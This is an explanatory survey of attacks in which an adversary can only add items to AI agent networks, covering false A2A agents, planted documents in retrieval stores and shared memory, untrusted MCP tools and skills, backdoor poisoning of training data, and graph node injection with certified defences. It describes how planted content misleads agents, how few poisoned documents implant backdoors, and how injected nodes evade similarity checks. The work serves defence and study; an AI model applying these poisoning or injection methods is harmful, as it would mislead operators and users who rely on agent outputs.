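# Adversaries That Can Only Add: False Agents, Planted Documents and Fake Tools in AI Agent Networks

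## How agent networks take in new participants, documents and tools

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps. It can use other software to search a database, send an email or place an order. Agents that exchange messages, read shared collections of text and call outside tools form an agent network.

Many agent networks are open, meaning that people the operator has never met can add agents, documents or tools. An injection-only adversary is an attacker who can add such items but cannot change or remove existing ones. Similar problems arose before language models. Online communities have long had members who run several accounts each, and software repositories have had to deal with harmful packages that strangers upload. How far the lessons from those cases apply to agents depends mainly on who can add a new item, who reviews it before it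 enters the network, and how it then affects what an agent does.

### The agent, and a running example

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. The language model plans how to make progress on the task, the agent acts with the tools it has, and the model receives the outcome as an observation before the loop repeats. ("Plan" means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.) Ordinary software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and the results back into text, and may stop to ask a person for approval. Further software, called the scaffold, gives the model particular tools and sometimes a memory.

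Most outside material comes in at the observation step. Messages from other agents, pages from searches and tool outputs all reach the model as text, alongside its user's instructions, and any of it can shape the next plan.

A company's purchasing assistant, for example, is an agent, and the company is its principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. When an employee requests forty laptops, the assistant asks agents that act for other buyers, for resellers and for a review service for their opinions of a few models. It searches a store of product pages, reviews and news stories that a crawler gathers from the public web. Then it picks a price-comparison tool from an open registry, a directory where agents or their users find tools, skills or other agents, and orders from the cheapest seller the tool returns.

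A stranger can add to this system by running one of the agents that answer the queries, writing a page that ends up in the store, or publishing a tool in the registry. None of these requires changing the assistant's model or instructions, which the company controls throughout.

### The first point of entry: other agents

Reid and colleagues use "multi-agent system" to mean one in which agents can affect what other agents do or know. The link between two agents may be a structured call from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, or a set of files that both read and write. When one organisation runs every agent, it decides for itself whether to add another. The purchasing assistant, however, depends on other firms for useful opinions. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a traveller who hands a trip to one agent,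 which arranges it with the agents of hotel and train companies.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents run by different parties. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how two agents make contact. An agent's owner writes an agent card, a short file that gives the agent's name, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in, and places the card at a fixed path on the owner's web domain. Another party's agent fetches the card, connects and sends a message. It receives either a direct answer or a task with an identifier, which it can use to follow the task until the work succeeds or fails. The protocol does not reveal the replying agent's model, memory, tools or internal plan.

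Anyone with a web domain can therefore publish an agent that others can reach. A2A has no standard registry that vets newcomers. Operators who want one use a curated catalogue or build their own index, Ghumare writes in the guide's second part, and a language model or the operator's own routing table matches each task to an agent. A card can carry a digital signature, which proves that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. The protocol leaves the party that fetched the card to decide whether to trust that holder.

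A new agent can influence another agent's model in two ways. The text of its card enters that model's input and helps determine which agent gets the work (Ghumare compares the example requests on a card to product copy). Its replies then come back to the model as observations. If the purchasing assistant collects five opinions on a laptop, it cannot tell from the five cards whether the agents belong to five firms or one.

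More than 150 organisations support A2A, but supporting it takes little effort, and this point of entry is still used less than that number might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding agents that start worker agents for parts of a job. These findings come from a selection of firms and could soon be out of date, because the market is changing quickly. Reid and colleagues also found that agents came into contact without anyone planning it. Different employees' agents met through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

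### The second: knowledge stores and shared memory

A language model on its own lacks information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes makes up facts. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, reduces both problems by looking up relevant texts before the model answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into three components: a knowledge store, which is a collection of documents or memories from which agents retrieve text; a retriever, which searches the store; and a reader, which is the language model that answers from the retrieved texts.

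The usual method is top-k retrieval. A neural network called an encoder turns each text T in the store into a list of numbers, g(T). A second encoder, or sometimes the same one, turns the question Q into a list f(Q). The relevance score of a text is then

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where Sim measures how closely the two lists match, for example by the angle between them when one treats them as arrows in space. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores and hands them to the reader together with the question.

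One store in the experiments of Zou and colleagues held 2,681,468 texts. With k set to 5, the reader would see only the five highest-scoring texts, so a new text needs only to rank among the top five to be read. The score depends only on the question and the text, unless the operator adds a separate step that accounts for who wrote the text or whether it is true.

Who can add a document depends on where the store gets its material. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia editors, anyone who posts news or runs a website if the store draws on the internet, and insiders if the store is private to a company. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. The purchasing assistant's store draws on the web. The company chooses which sites the crawler visits, but no employee reads the pages before the assistant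 does. A manufacturer's data sheet and an anonymous review go into the same ranking.

Shared memory differs from such a store because agents themselves write to it. In the simplest case it is a folder where several agents save and read notes, one of the kinds of link that Reid and colleagues describe. The natural safeguard is to restrict which agents can write to it, but this does not check whether their notes are accurate. An outsider without write access can still influence what an agent saves. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads a glowing review of a reseller and saves the note "reliable, ships in two days". A month later the company's invoicing agent reads the note. The claim now looks like the company's own knowledge, and unless the assistant recorded its source, the invoicing agent cannot trace it to an anonymous page.

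### The third: tools and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that has since taken in A2A as well. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. The growth is clear, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

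Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts of MCP. The host is the application the user runs, and it manages the connection to the model. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates a client for each server to carry requests and replies. The host also controls which servers it connects to and what needs the user's consent. It does not share the full conversation with servers, so a price-comparison server receives the laptop's model number but not the company's budget, unless the assistant's model includes the budget in the request.

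A tool call begins when the client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The model reads the list, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model also reads. A publisher's words therefore reach the model both in the description that guides its choice and in the result. The list may also change, so a server that a company approved in March can offer a new tool in June.

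The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so developers can build hosts without this option. It does require clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are its publisher's statements about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Hosts and users find servers through registries. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and is still in preview. It holds no code, only entries that give a server's name, its description, and either a download location or a network address. Model Context Protocol (2025) called these details "self-reported information" at the launch. To publish, a developer must prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain, and the entry's name must begin with that account or domain, according to the Model Context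 Protocol project's authentication guide. The check covers only the name, and the project warns in its publishing tutorial that, for a server on the internet, the registry does not verify that the publisher controls the address in the entry.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves any security checks to the package repositories that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Host applications are supposed to read those marketplaces instead of the official list. The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they don't remove servers that have security vulnerabilities or duplicate others. In their moderation policy, they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A removed server usually stays visible in the registry's data with the status "deleted", and each marketplace has to act on that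 status itself. How thoroughly a stranger's price-comparison tool is checked before it reaches the purchasing assistant therefore depends mostly on which marketplace the company's software reads.

A skill, a newer kind of addition, is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that when an agent starts up, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's request. The full instructions load only when a task calls for them, and they can include code for the agent to run. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard, and the standard's home page, Agent Skills, invites contributions from anyone. A skill influences the agent more directly than an MCP tool, which runs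 on a server and returns a result, because the model follows the skill's text as guidance on how to do the job. The format is simple enough for anyone to write a skill, and the user who installs it may be the only person who examines it.

### Why operators accept additions from strangers

If an operator closed all three points of entry, the purchasing assistant would know only the suppliers, prices and tools that the company had already entered by hand. The first reason to keep them open is that no single company can build agents for every hotel, railway and reseller, which is why the agents that Kong and colleagues describe specialise. Tools present the same problem, since without a registry a user would have to find, evaluate and configure each server by hand, according to Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*.

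Document stores draw on the web to stay current. The assistant needs information such as a laptop's price or a reseller's bankruptcy within days. If an editor had to approve each page, the store could add pages only as fast as the editor could review them.

The registry's maintainers keep duplicates because they allow competition. Buyers can choose among ten price-comparison tools, and a newcomer can offer a better one. The first of MCP's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". On 5 December 2026 AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, an independent count, listed 78,140 servers, nearly all of them from the official registry. It had install figures for only about a third of them, and ten servers accounted for about 65 percent of the installs it could measure. For most of the servers, buyers therefore cannot use popularity as even a rough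 sign of quality.

Some companies accept outside tools but do their own checking. Meghana Somasundara and Rush Tehrani write in an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation that Uber, which has more than 1,500 active agents a month, runs its own registry and a gateway for tool calls, and examines outside servers far more strictly than those its engineers build. This takes staff, so a smaller firm's purchasing assistant is more likely to use a public marketplace's listings without further checks.

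## What it means that an adversary can only add

A stranger who runs an agent, writes a web page or publishes a tool adds to the purchasing assistant's network without changing anything already in it. Researchers have formally defined this limit. The exact wording matters because a defence that works against added items can fail against an attacker with more access.

### The definition

Let S be the set of items a system holds, such as its documents or the agents it can consult. The adversary chooses a set G of new items, with at most B items in it. B is the adversary's budget. For a task q, the system then produces

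f(q, S ∪ G)

instead of f(q, S), and every item in S stays exactly as it was. An attack aimed at a particular result a* succeeds when f(q, S ∪ G) = a*.

Items in S can still lose their influence. If the assistant's retriever passes on five pages and the adversary's five pages score highest, the reader receives none of the honest pages, even though they are all still in the store. The operator also sees only the combined set, with no labels showing which items belong to G. If the operator had a reliable list of S, it could ignore everything else, but the assistant would then miss the new prices and sellers that were the reason for opening the system.

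How serious an attack is depends on more than the attacker's budget. A full threat model states what the attacker can do, knows and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Studies differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. In *Confundo* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval, the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and cannot send it questions. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, describes attackers who repeatedly query the deployed agent and adjust their text each time, sometimes over hundreds of runs per task. An operator might notice hundreds of odd runs in a log, but an attacker who never contacts the system leaves no such runs to find.

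When the added items are participants, their links matter. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits both the number of nodes an adversary can add to a graph and the links each may have. The equivalent question for an agent network is whether a new agent can message anyone or has to wait until others contact it.

How far an attacker can adapt depends on when it must choose its content. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which examines attacks on agents doing long tasks, fixes the attacker's content before the agent's run begins. An attacker who operates a live agent or tool server can instead tailor each reply to the last message, and is therefore a stronger adversary with the same budget.

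An attacker may want one particular result or general damage, and the same attack can be much better at achieving one than the other. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave language models ten passages per question: six planted ones that supported a false answer, two that supported the correct one, and two others. With its usual search results and no planted passages, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly. Given the ten passages, it answered 18.9 percent correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 21.2 percent, declined to answer 36.0 percent, and gave some other wrong answer to the rest. The attack was therefore much better at preventing correct answers than at producing the chosen false one.

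### Four threats that need different access

The attack most similar to adding is altering. *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates attacks that change the original graph without adding nodes from attacks that add nodes and leave the original intact. The attacker in *PIPETTE* is a borderline case, because it can replace what an agent observes, but the replacement keeps the original data and adds the attacker's text alongside it. An attacker who can alter items freely could also delete a bad review of a reseller, which is impossible by adding alone.

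Taking over an honest agent is also different from adding a new one. It causes what engineers call a Byzantine failure, in which a component stops following the rules and may do anything. Suppose the purchasing assistant asks nine honest agents about a laptop and follows the majority. An attacker who takes over five of them wins five votes to four, but an attacker who can only add agents needs ten, because all nine honest votes still count. A captured agent also keeps its reputation and permissions, which a new agent has to earn.

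Some tests mix these kinds of access. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 attack cases for multi-agent systems. The attacker may insert malicious text, change the standing instructions of existing agents, or add harmful tools. The benchmark's "colluding agents" are existing agents with altered instructions, so their results do not show how well a network withstands new false agents. A single score over all the attacks would be even harder to interpret.

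An attacker who intercepts messages sits between two honest agents and reads, blocks or changes what they send. Encryption and digital signatures defend well against this, but they do little against a newcomer who signs misleading messages with its own valid key. The effects of the two attacks can look alike from outside. If an honest agent reads a planted page and repeats its claims to another agent, the second agent receives a corrupted message although nobody has tampered with the channel. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) therefore lists planted documents and messages between agents as separate routes for an attacker who controls content but none of the agents.

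Prompt injection, the most familiar term in this area, refers to text containing instructions that a model follows against its user's wishes. The term doesn't specify how the text got there. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker's words are in a web page or email that the agent reads. *Blocking at the Boundary* lists six places where such text can appear, including both files the attacker created and files that already existed. An injection-only adversary might not write any instructions. For example, a page with a false price can send the assistant to the wrong seller because the assistant treats the price as correct.

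### Adding to training data

An adversary can also add documents to the text a developer uses to train a model. This fits the formula, with the training corpus as S, but the effect lasts longer. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and deleting the documents afterwards does not undo that change.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training corpus. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each corpus included 100, 250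 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

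The 250-document result left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, and whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Work in 2026 bears on both questions and suggests that the figure of 250 is specific to one simple behaviour.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, carried out 161 fine-tuning runs in which the hidden behaviour was an unauthorised tool call. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where these made up 49 percent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The count again decided the outcome, but the number was higher. (Their attacker trains and publishes the whole model, which is far more access than adding.)

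In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a corpus with planted documents, then gave them clean assistant training. In one run of their largest, 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents led to the hidden action on 1.4 percent of test prompts, where a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts produced the action. About 200 times as many documents raised the figure to 20.0 percent, and to over 90 percent with another kind of trigger. A backdoor can therefore survive clean assistant training, but a few thousand documents had little effect.

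Larger models kept more of the backdoor in those experiments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference between brands. Instruction tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in the smallest model and under 15 percent in the two largest. Brand preferences differ from triggered actions, and all these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so the trend at full scale remains uncertain.

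The near-constant count of bad documents is a finding about targeted triggers. General damage depends instead on the share of the training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative loss was roughly C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does less harm as the corpus grows.

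### Hard cases

Zou and colleagues, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *InceptionRAG* (2026) all count a malicious edit to a Wikipedia page as an injected text. Whether this is right depends on what counts as an item. If the item is the page, every edit alters S. But Lee and Kim used a store that holds Wikipedia as 21 million passages of 100 words each. There, a new paragraph at the end of an article becomes a new passage and leaves nearly all the others unchanged, whereas changing a figure in the middle overwrites the correct one.

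*On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, applies a similar limit within a single document. The attacker may insert text at certain places but cannot edit, delete, replace or reorder the existing text. A sensible test of whether an attack only adds is whether the system can still find all the original text. An edit that deletes the right answer fails this test and also defeats any defence that relies on honest passages outnumbering planted ones.

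A tool that its own publisher changes after approval is harder to classify. If the publisher was hostile from the start, the tool was always part of G, and the threat model has to let items in G change over time. If a hostile buyer acquired the tool from an honest publisher, the buyer changed an item in S. The company can avoid the problem by pinning the tool, which means running only the exact version it approved. Each later version is then a new item that needs its own approval.

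An attacker might take over one reseller's agent and use it to register twenty more. An injection-only model covers the twenty additions but not the takeover. The new agents are more dangerous because the captured agent can vouch for them to partners who already trust it. If the captured agent instead only claims to pass on the views of twenty other agents, the attacker has added no agents, and the assistant should count one opinion.

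A manufacturer may publish an accurate page that praises its laptop and leaves out every rival. If the aim is to change what assistants recommend, the page is a planted document even though it is accurate. The formal definition restricts the adversary's access but doesn't mention truth or harm. Someone has to decide separately which kinds of influence are illegitimate, and ordinary marketing makes that difficult. In a small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026), models choosing between similar booking agents strongly favoured the one with the more positive description. Limiting how much any one source can contribute would help more in such cases than fact-checking, which would find nothing to remove.

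Finally, an honest agent may save a wrong delivery time in the company's shared memory, which misleads the next agent to read it just as an adversary's note would. Some defences also cover honest mistakes. A certificate, for example, is a proof that an output cannot change if an adversary adds no more than a stated number of items, and it holds whatever the author's motive. But nothing limits the number of honest errors, and a busy network could produce more of them than the certificate allows for. Provenance, a checkable record of who produced an item and where it came from, helps the company trace the note afterwards, but it doesn't warn readers when a trustworthy author's note is wrong.

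### Is addition the realistic threat?

The case for studying this adversary rests on three premises: open systems protect the items they already hold, adding new ones takes little effort, and additions influence outputs. These premises are good reason to think that almost anyone can attack by adding, but much weaker reason to assume that attackers can do nothing else.

Existing items are best protected where each has an owner. Chen and colleagues say that changing an existing graph is impractical in many real settings, and Zhu and colleagues note that a member of a social network can open new accounts but usually cannot manipulate other people's. The official MCP Registry protects entries in a similar way by tying each name to an account or domain.

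The web is less secure, because anyone can edit most of Wikipedia and web addresses change hands. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, at about $60. The dataset lists images by web address, and the attacker buys expired domains still on that list, a method Graf and colleagues also describe. This changes what existing entries deliver, so the $60 figure doesn't show that adding new entries is cheap. An operator whose store draws on the web should plan for altered items as well as added ones.

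Publishing a page is easy, but the page still has to enter the system. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls it realistic to assume that an attacker can get documents in, because many document stores draw on sites that users can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. *ToxicRAG* (2026), whose attacker adds a single document per question, leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow that access.

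Graf and colleagues measured the gap for training data by simulating public comments on crawled pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the developer's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product,

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. By their estimate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated posting could bring this within reach, but it is a much larger job than writing 250 pages. Text in automated web adverts did not get through at all. The purchasing assistant's crawler may well filter less than a model developer does, so its owner would need to measure the rate separately.

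There is good evidence that additions influence outputs once they reach the model, though the size of the effect varies. When Lee and Kim let the search system rank six planted passages against the real ones, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer rose by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points across five models, and the share answered correctly fell by 8.5 to 15.5 points. The rise in attacker's answers is far below the success rate of over 90 percent that Zou and colleagues reported with other models and questions. Even the lower figures may overstate the effect of a real attack, because Lee and Kim put the planted passages straight into the final round of ranking. In a live system, the passages would first have to reach that round from among 21 million others.

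## What experiments on graphs show about adding nodes

Researchers were measuring how added members affect a network several years before companies began connecting language agents. They worked with graphs, which are sets of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. A node might stand for a research paper that links to the papers it cites, or for an account on a shopping site. These experiments set an exact limit on how much an injection-only adversary can add, so its effect can be compared directly with that of an attacker who alters the existing graph.

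### How an added node reaches its neighbours

A graph neural network is a model that labels each node using information about the node and its neighbours. Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features, such as counts of the words in a paper. The network then works in layers. In each layer it averages a node's numbers with its neighbours' numbers, multiplies the average by weights it learned in training, and replaces negative results with zero. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, write the rule for one widely used design as

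h_v^(k) = ReLU(W^(k) · mean{h_u^(k−1)}), where u runs over v and its neighbours.

h_v^(k) is the list of numbers for node v after layer k, W^(k) holds the weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. After two layers, a node's label can depend on its neighbours' neighbours, so an added node can affect nodes it has no link to. Online services use such networks to find fake accounts, fake reviews and fraudulent payments, which gives fraudsters a reason to mislead the networks.

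Chen and colleagues define graph injection as an attack that adds at most Δ nodes, each with between one and b links. Each feature of a new node must lie between the lowest and highest values in the original graph. In graph modification, the attacker instead changes the features or links of existing nodes, up to a limit on the total number of changes. Both attackers act after training and cannot see the network's design or weights.

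Sun and colleagues (2019) and Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that adding a few nodes could lower a network's accuracy. Stronger attacks soon replaced theirs. In 2022, Chen and colleagues explained when adding nodes works better than altering the existing graph and when it works worse.

### When adding does more damage than altering

Their first theorem concerns a linearised network, which omits the step that removes negative numbers, so each layer only takes a weighted average. It assumes that the trained network is fixed, every node has at least one link, both budgets are tiny compared with the graph, and both attackers use their budgets optimally. It shows that for any modification budget, there is an injection budget no larger that does at least as much damage.

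For example, suppose a graph links online sellers that share customers. Each seller has a praise score and a complaint score, both ranging from −2 to 2 across the graph. A graph neural network averages a seller's scores with its neighbours' and labels the seller reliable unless average complaints exceed average praise. Seller A and its three neighbours each have praise of 2 and complaints of 1, so each contributes +1 (praise minus complaints). The worst existing sellers have praise of 1 and complaints of 2, so each contributes −1.

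An attacker who can only link A to existing sellers needs five links to change A's label, since 4 − 5 = −1. An attacker who adds sellers can give them praise of −2 and complaints of 2. Both numbers are within the normal range, although no real seller combines them. Each new seller contributes −4, so two are enough, since 4 − 8 = −4. The proof also relies on the attacker's freedom to choose a new node's features. The new node can reproduce the effect of any link that a modifier would add, and the attacker can then choose features that increase the effect.

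That freedom also makes the attack easier to defend against. In most graphs, linked nodes tend to resemble each other, a property called homophily. A defence can measure the similarity of linked nodes, for example by the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, and ignore links that score too low. In the example, A's similarity to a bad but real seller is 0.8, and its similarity to an invented one is about −0.3. A rule that drops links scoring zero or below removes the links to both invented sellers, so A keeps its label. The modifier's five links pass this check and still change A's label.

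The second theorem of Chen and colleagues proves a precise version of this reversal under narrower assumptions. It assumes that each node's features reveal its label perfectly. The injection attack starts from a modification attack that only adds links, replaces each added link with a new node, and adjusts that node's features step by step against a linearised network to increase the damage. The defence removes every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest link similarity in the clean graph. Under these conditions, injection does no more damage than the modification attack it came from. The theorem also assumes that the adversary ignores the defence, but a real adversary may take it into account.

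Chen and colleagues therefore also tested injection in which the new nodes had to keep some resemblance to their neighbours, against 38 defence models on 6 benchmark graphs. These are the results on Cora, a small graph of research papers, for five attack methods with and without that constraint:

| Percent of papers labelled correctly | No attack | Unconstrained injection | Injection that keeps the resemblance |
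|---|---|---|---|
| Best defence that prunes dissimilar links | 85.7 | 83.1–83.6 | 42.2–57.0 |
| Best defence with extra hardening | 87.3 | 85.4–85.9 | 75.3–79.5 |
| Model that ignores links | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

The pruning defence almost cancelled the unconstrained attacks, but against the constrained ones it did worse than a model that ignores links. The hardened defences, which included networks trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, lost much less accuracy. Averaged over all 38 models, the constraint lowered accuracy by only another 2 to 6 percentage points on Cora. The collapse was therefore specific to defences that relied on resemblance. Keeping the resemblance also made the attack somewhat weaker against networks with no defence.

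Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the check by comparing the predicted labels of two linked nodes. A prediction depends on a node's surroundings as well as its features, so copying features alone is less likely to pass the check. However, the predictions come from a network trained on the attacked graph. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that poor predictions would lead to poor pruning, so they alternate between removing links and retraining, in the hope that each step improves the other.

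### Guarantees that hold whatever the new nodes contain

When a defence judges nodes by their content, an adversary can learn from it what to imitate. A certificate avoids this problem because it relies on the number of nodes added. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such certificate for general node labelling when an adversary injects nodes.

The method makes many copies of the graph and randomly deletes links in each. For each node, it deletes all the links with probability p_n, and it also deletes each individual link with probability p_e. An ordinary classifier then labels the node of interest in every copy, and the method returns the most frequent label.

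Suppose the adversary adds ρ nodes with at most τ links each. In some copies the random deletions happen to remove every link the adversary added. The new nodes are then cut off and affect nobody, so the copy might just as well have come from the clean graph. The probability of this is

p̃ = [p_n + (1 − p_n)(p_e + p_n − p_e·p_n)^τ]^ρ.

The bracket covers two ways for a new node to be cut off. The node can lose all its links at once, or it can lose them separately, each because the link itself was deleted or because the node at the other end lost all its links.

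Let p_A be the winning label's share of the votes on the clean graph, and p_B the runner-up's share. At worst, the adversary wins every vote in the copies where one of its links survives. The winner then keeps at least p̃·p_A, and the runner-up gets at most p̃·p_B + (1 − p̃). The label therefore cannot change if

p̃(p_A − p_B + 1) > 1.

This condition does not depend on the new nodes' features, so the guarantee holds for any features. Because p_A − p_B is at most 1, p̃ must be greater than one half.

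In one setting, Lai and colleagues used p_n = 0.9 and p_e = 0.8. For ten added nodes with five links each, p̃ is about 0.91, and a lead of slightly more than 10 percentage points is enough for a certificate. If the method deleted only single links, all fifty added links would have to be deleted individually. This has a probability of 0.8^50, or about 0.000014, so no node could get a certificate.

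The drawback is that honest links disappear too. With these settings, a link between two existing nodes survives in only 0.2 percent of copies (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2), so the classifier relies mostly on each node's own features. Lai and colleagues point out that a model that ignores links is immune to nodes added after training. A certificate is therefore worth having only if the certified classifier is more accurate than that model, and they report only settings where it is.

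On Cora-ML, a larger graph of papers, the method guaranteed correct labels for 72.9 percent of test nodes when an adversary could add ten nodes with up to five links each after training. Its accuracy without an attack was 73.5 percent. An earlier method that deletes only single links was about 7 points more accurate without an attack, at 80.9 percent, but guaranteed no labels at this budget. When the adversary could add the nodes before training, a variant of the method guaranteed correct labels for 55.4 percent of test nodes.

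Lai and colleagues also tested a film recommender, which is closer to the purchasing assistant's work. Without an attack, 20.9 percent of the films it recommended were ones the users had in fact rated. With ten fake users each rating up to ten films, the guaranteed share was only 1.8 percent.

These figures are lower bounds, and actual accuracy can be much higher. When Lai and colleagues ran an attack that added fifty nodes to Cora-ML, one version of their method could certify only 2.1 percent of the nodes but labelled 76.2 percent correctly. The gap may mean that the guarantee is very cautious, or that this attack was far from the worst possible.

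Because the method estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) removes this risk for nodes added before training. A fixed rule assigns each node to one of 50 groups by its identifier. Each group has its own version of the graph, with only the links leading out from that group's nodes. A separate classifier learns from each version, and the 50 classifiers vote. An added node can pass information in only one version, so it changes at most one vote, however many links it has. If the vote is 34 to 16, any eight added nodes leave the winner ahead by at least 26 to 24.

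With 50 voters, the certificate can cover at most 25 added nodes. Accuracy without an attack fell from 73 to 68 percent on Cora-ML and barely changed on Citeseer, another graph of papers. The larger drawback is the extra computing, since the operator trains 50 classifiers instead of one. In Li and colleagues' comparison, their method certified more nodes than Lai and colleagues' method did. Li and Wang apply the same idea to changes made after training, and report certified accuracy of about 70 percent when the adversary adds or alters up to 200 nodes and links in total. Both certificates also cover deletions and altered features, so they protect against more than an adversary that can only add nodes.

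Li and colleagues assume that added nodes carry no training labels, so their guarantee doesn't cover an adversary whose new accounts come with labels such as "trusted seller". *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) addresses attacks on both labels and links. Testing has also become stricter. *AuditVotes* (2025) keeps the test nodes out of the training graph, because a model that has already seen the clean test graph can look more robust than it is.

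### Graphs whose nodes carry text

In many of these experiments, the adversary writes numbers directly into a new node's features. But a web page or an agent's reply consists of words, which the defender's software turns into numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this difference matters. An ordinary graph neural network labelled 87.2 percent of Cora's papers correctly. The best attack that set features directly reduced this to 31.1 percent, but when a language model wrote readable text for the new nodes, accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 86.2 percent.

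The most damaging combinations of numbers, like the seller with praise of −2 and complaints of 2, usually don't match any text a person would write. Text that Lei and colleagues derived from the damaging numbers did more harm but was incoherent. They found a compromise that was readable and still harmful, but defenders could easily weaken it by converting the text to numbers differently or by using a language model to make the predictions.

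*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined that last option with 13 models on six graphs whose nodes carry text. Some were graph neural networks, and others were language models that read a node and its neighbourhood as ordinary text or received the neighbourhood in a compressed numerical form. The table gives the average loss of accuracy relative to each model's accuracy without an attack.

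| Type of model | Added nodes | Added or deleted links | Rewritten text of existing nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural networks | 19.2% | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Language models given the graph in numerical form | 7.0% | 2.5% | 20.3% |
| Language models reading the graph as text | 0.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

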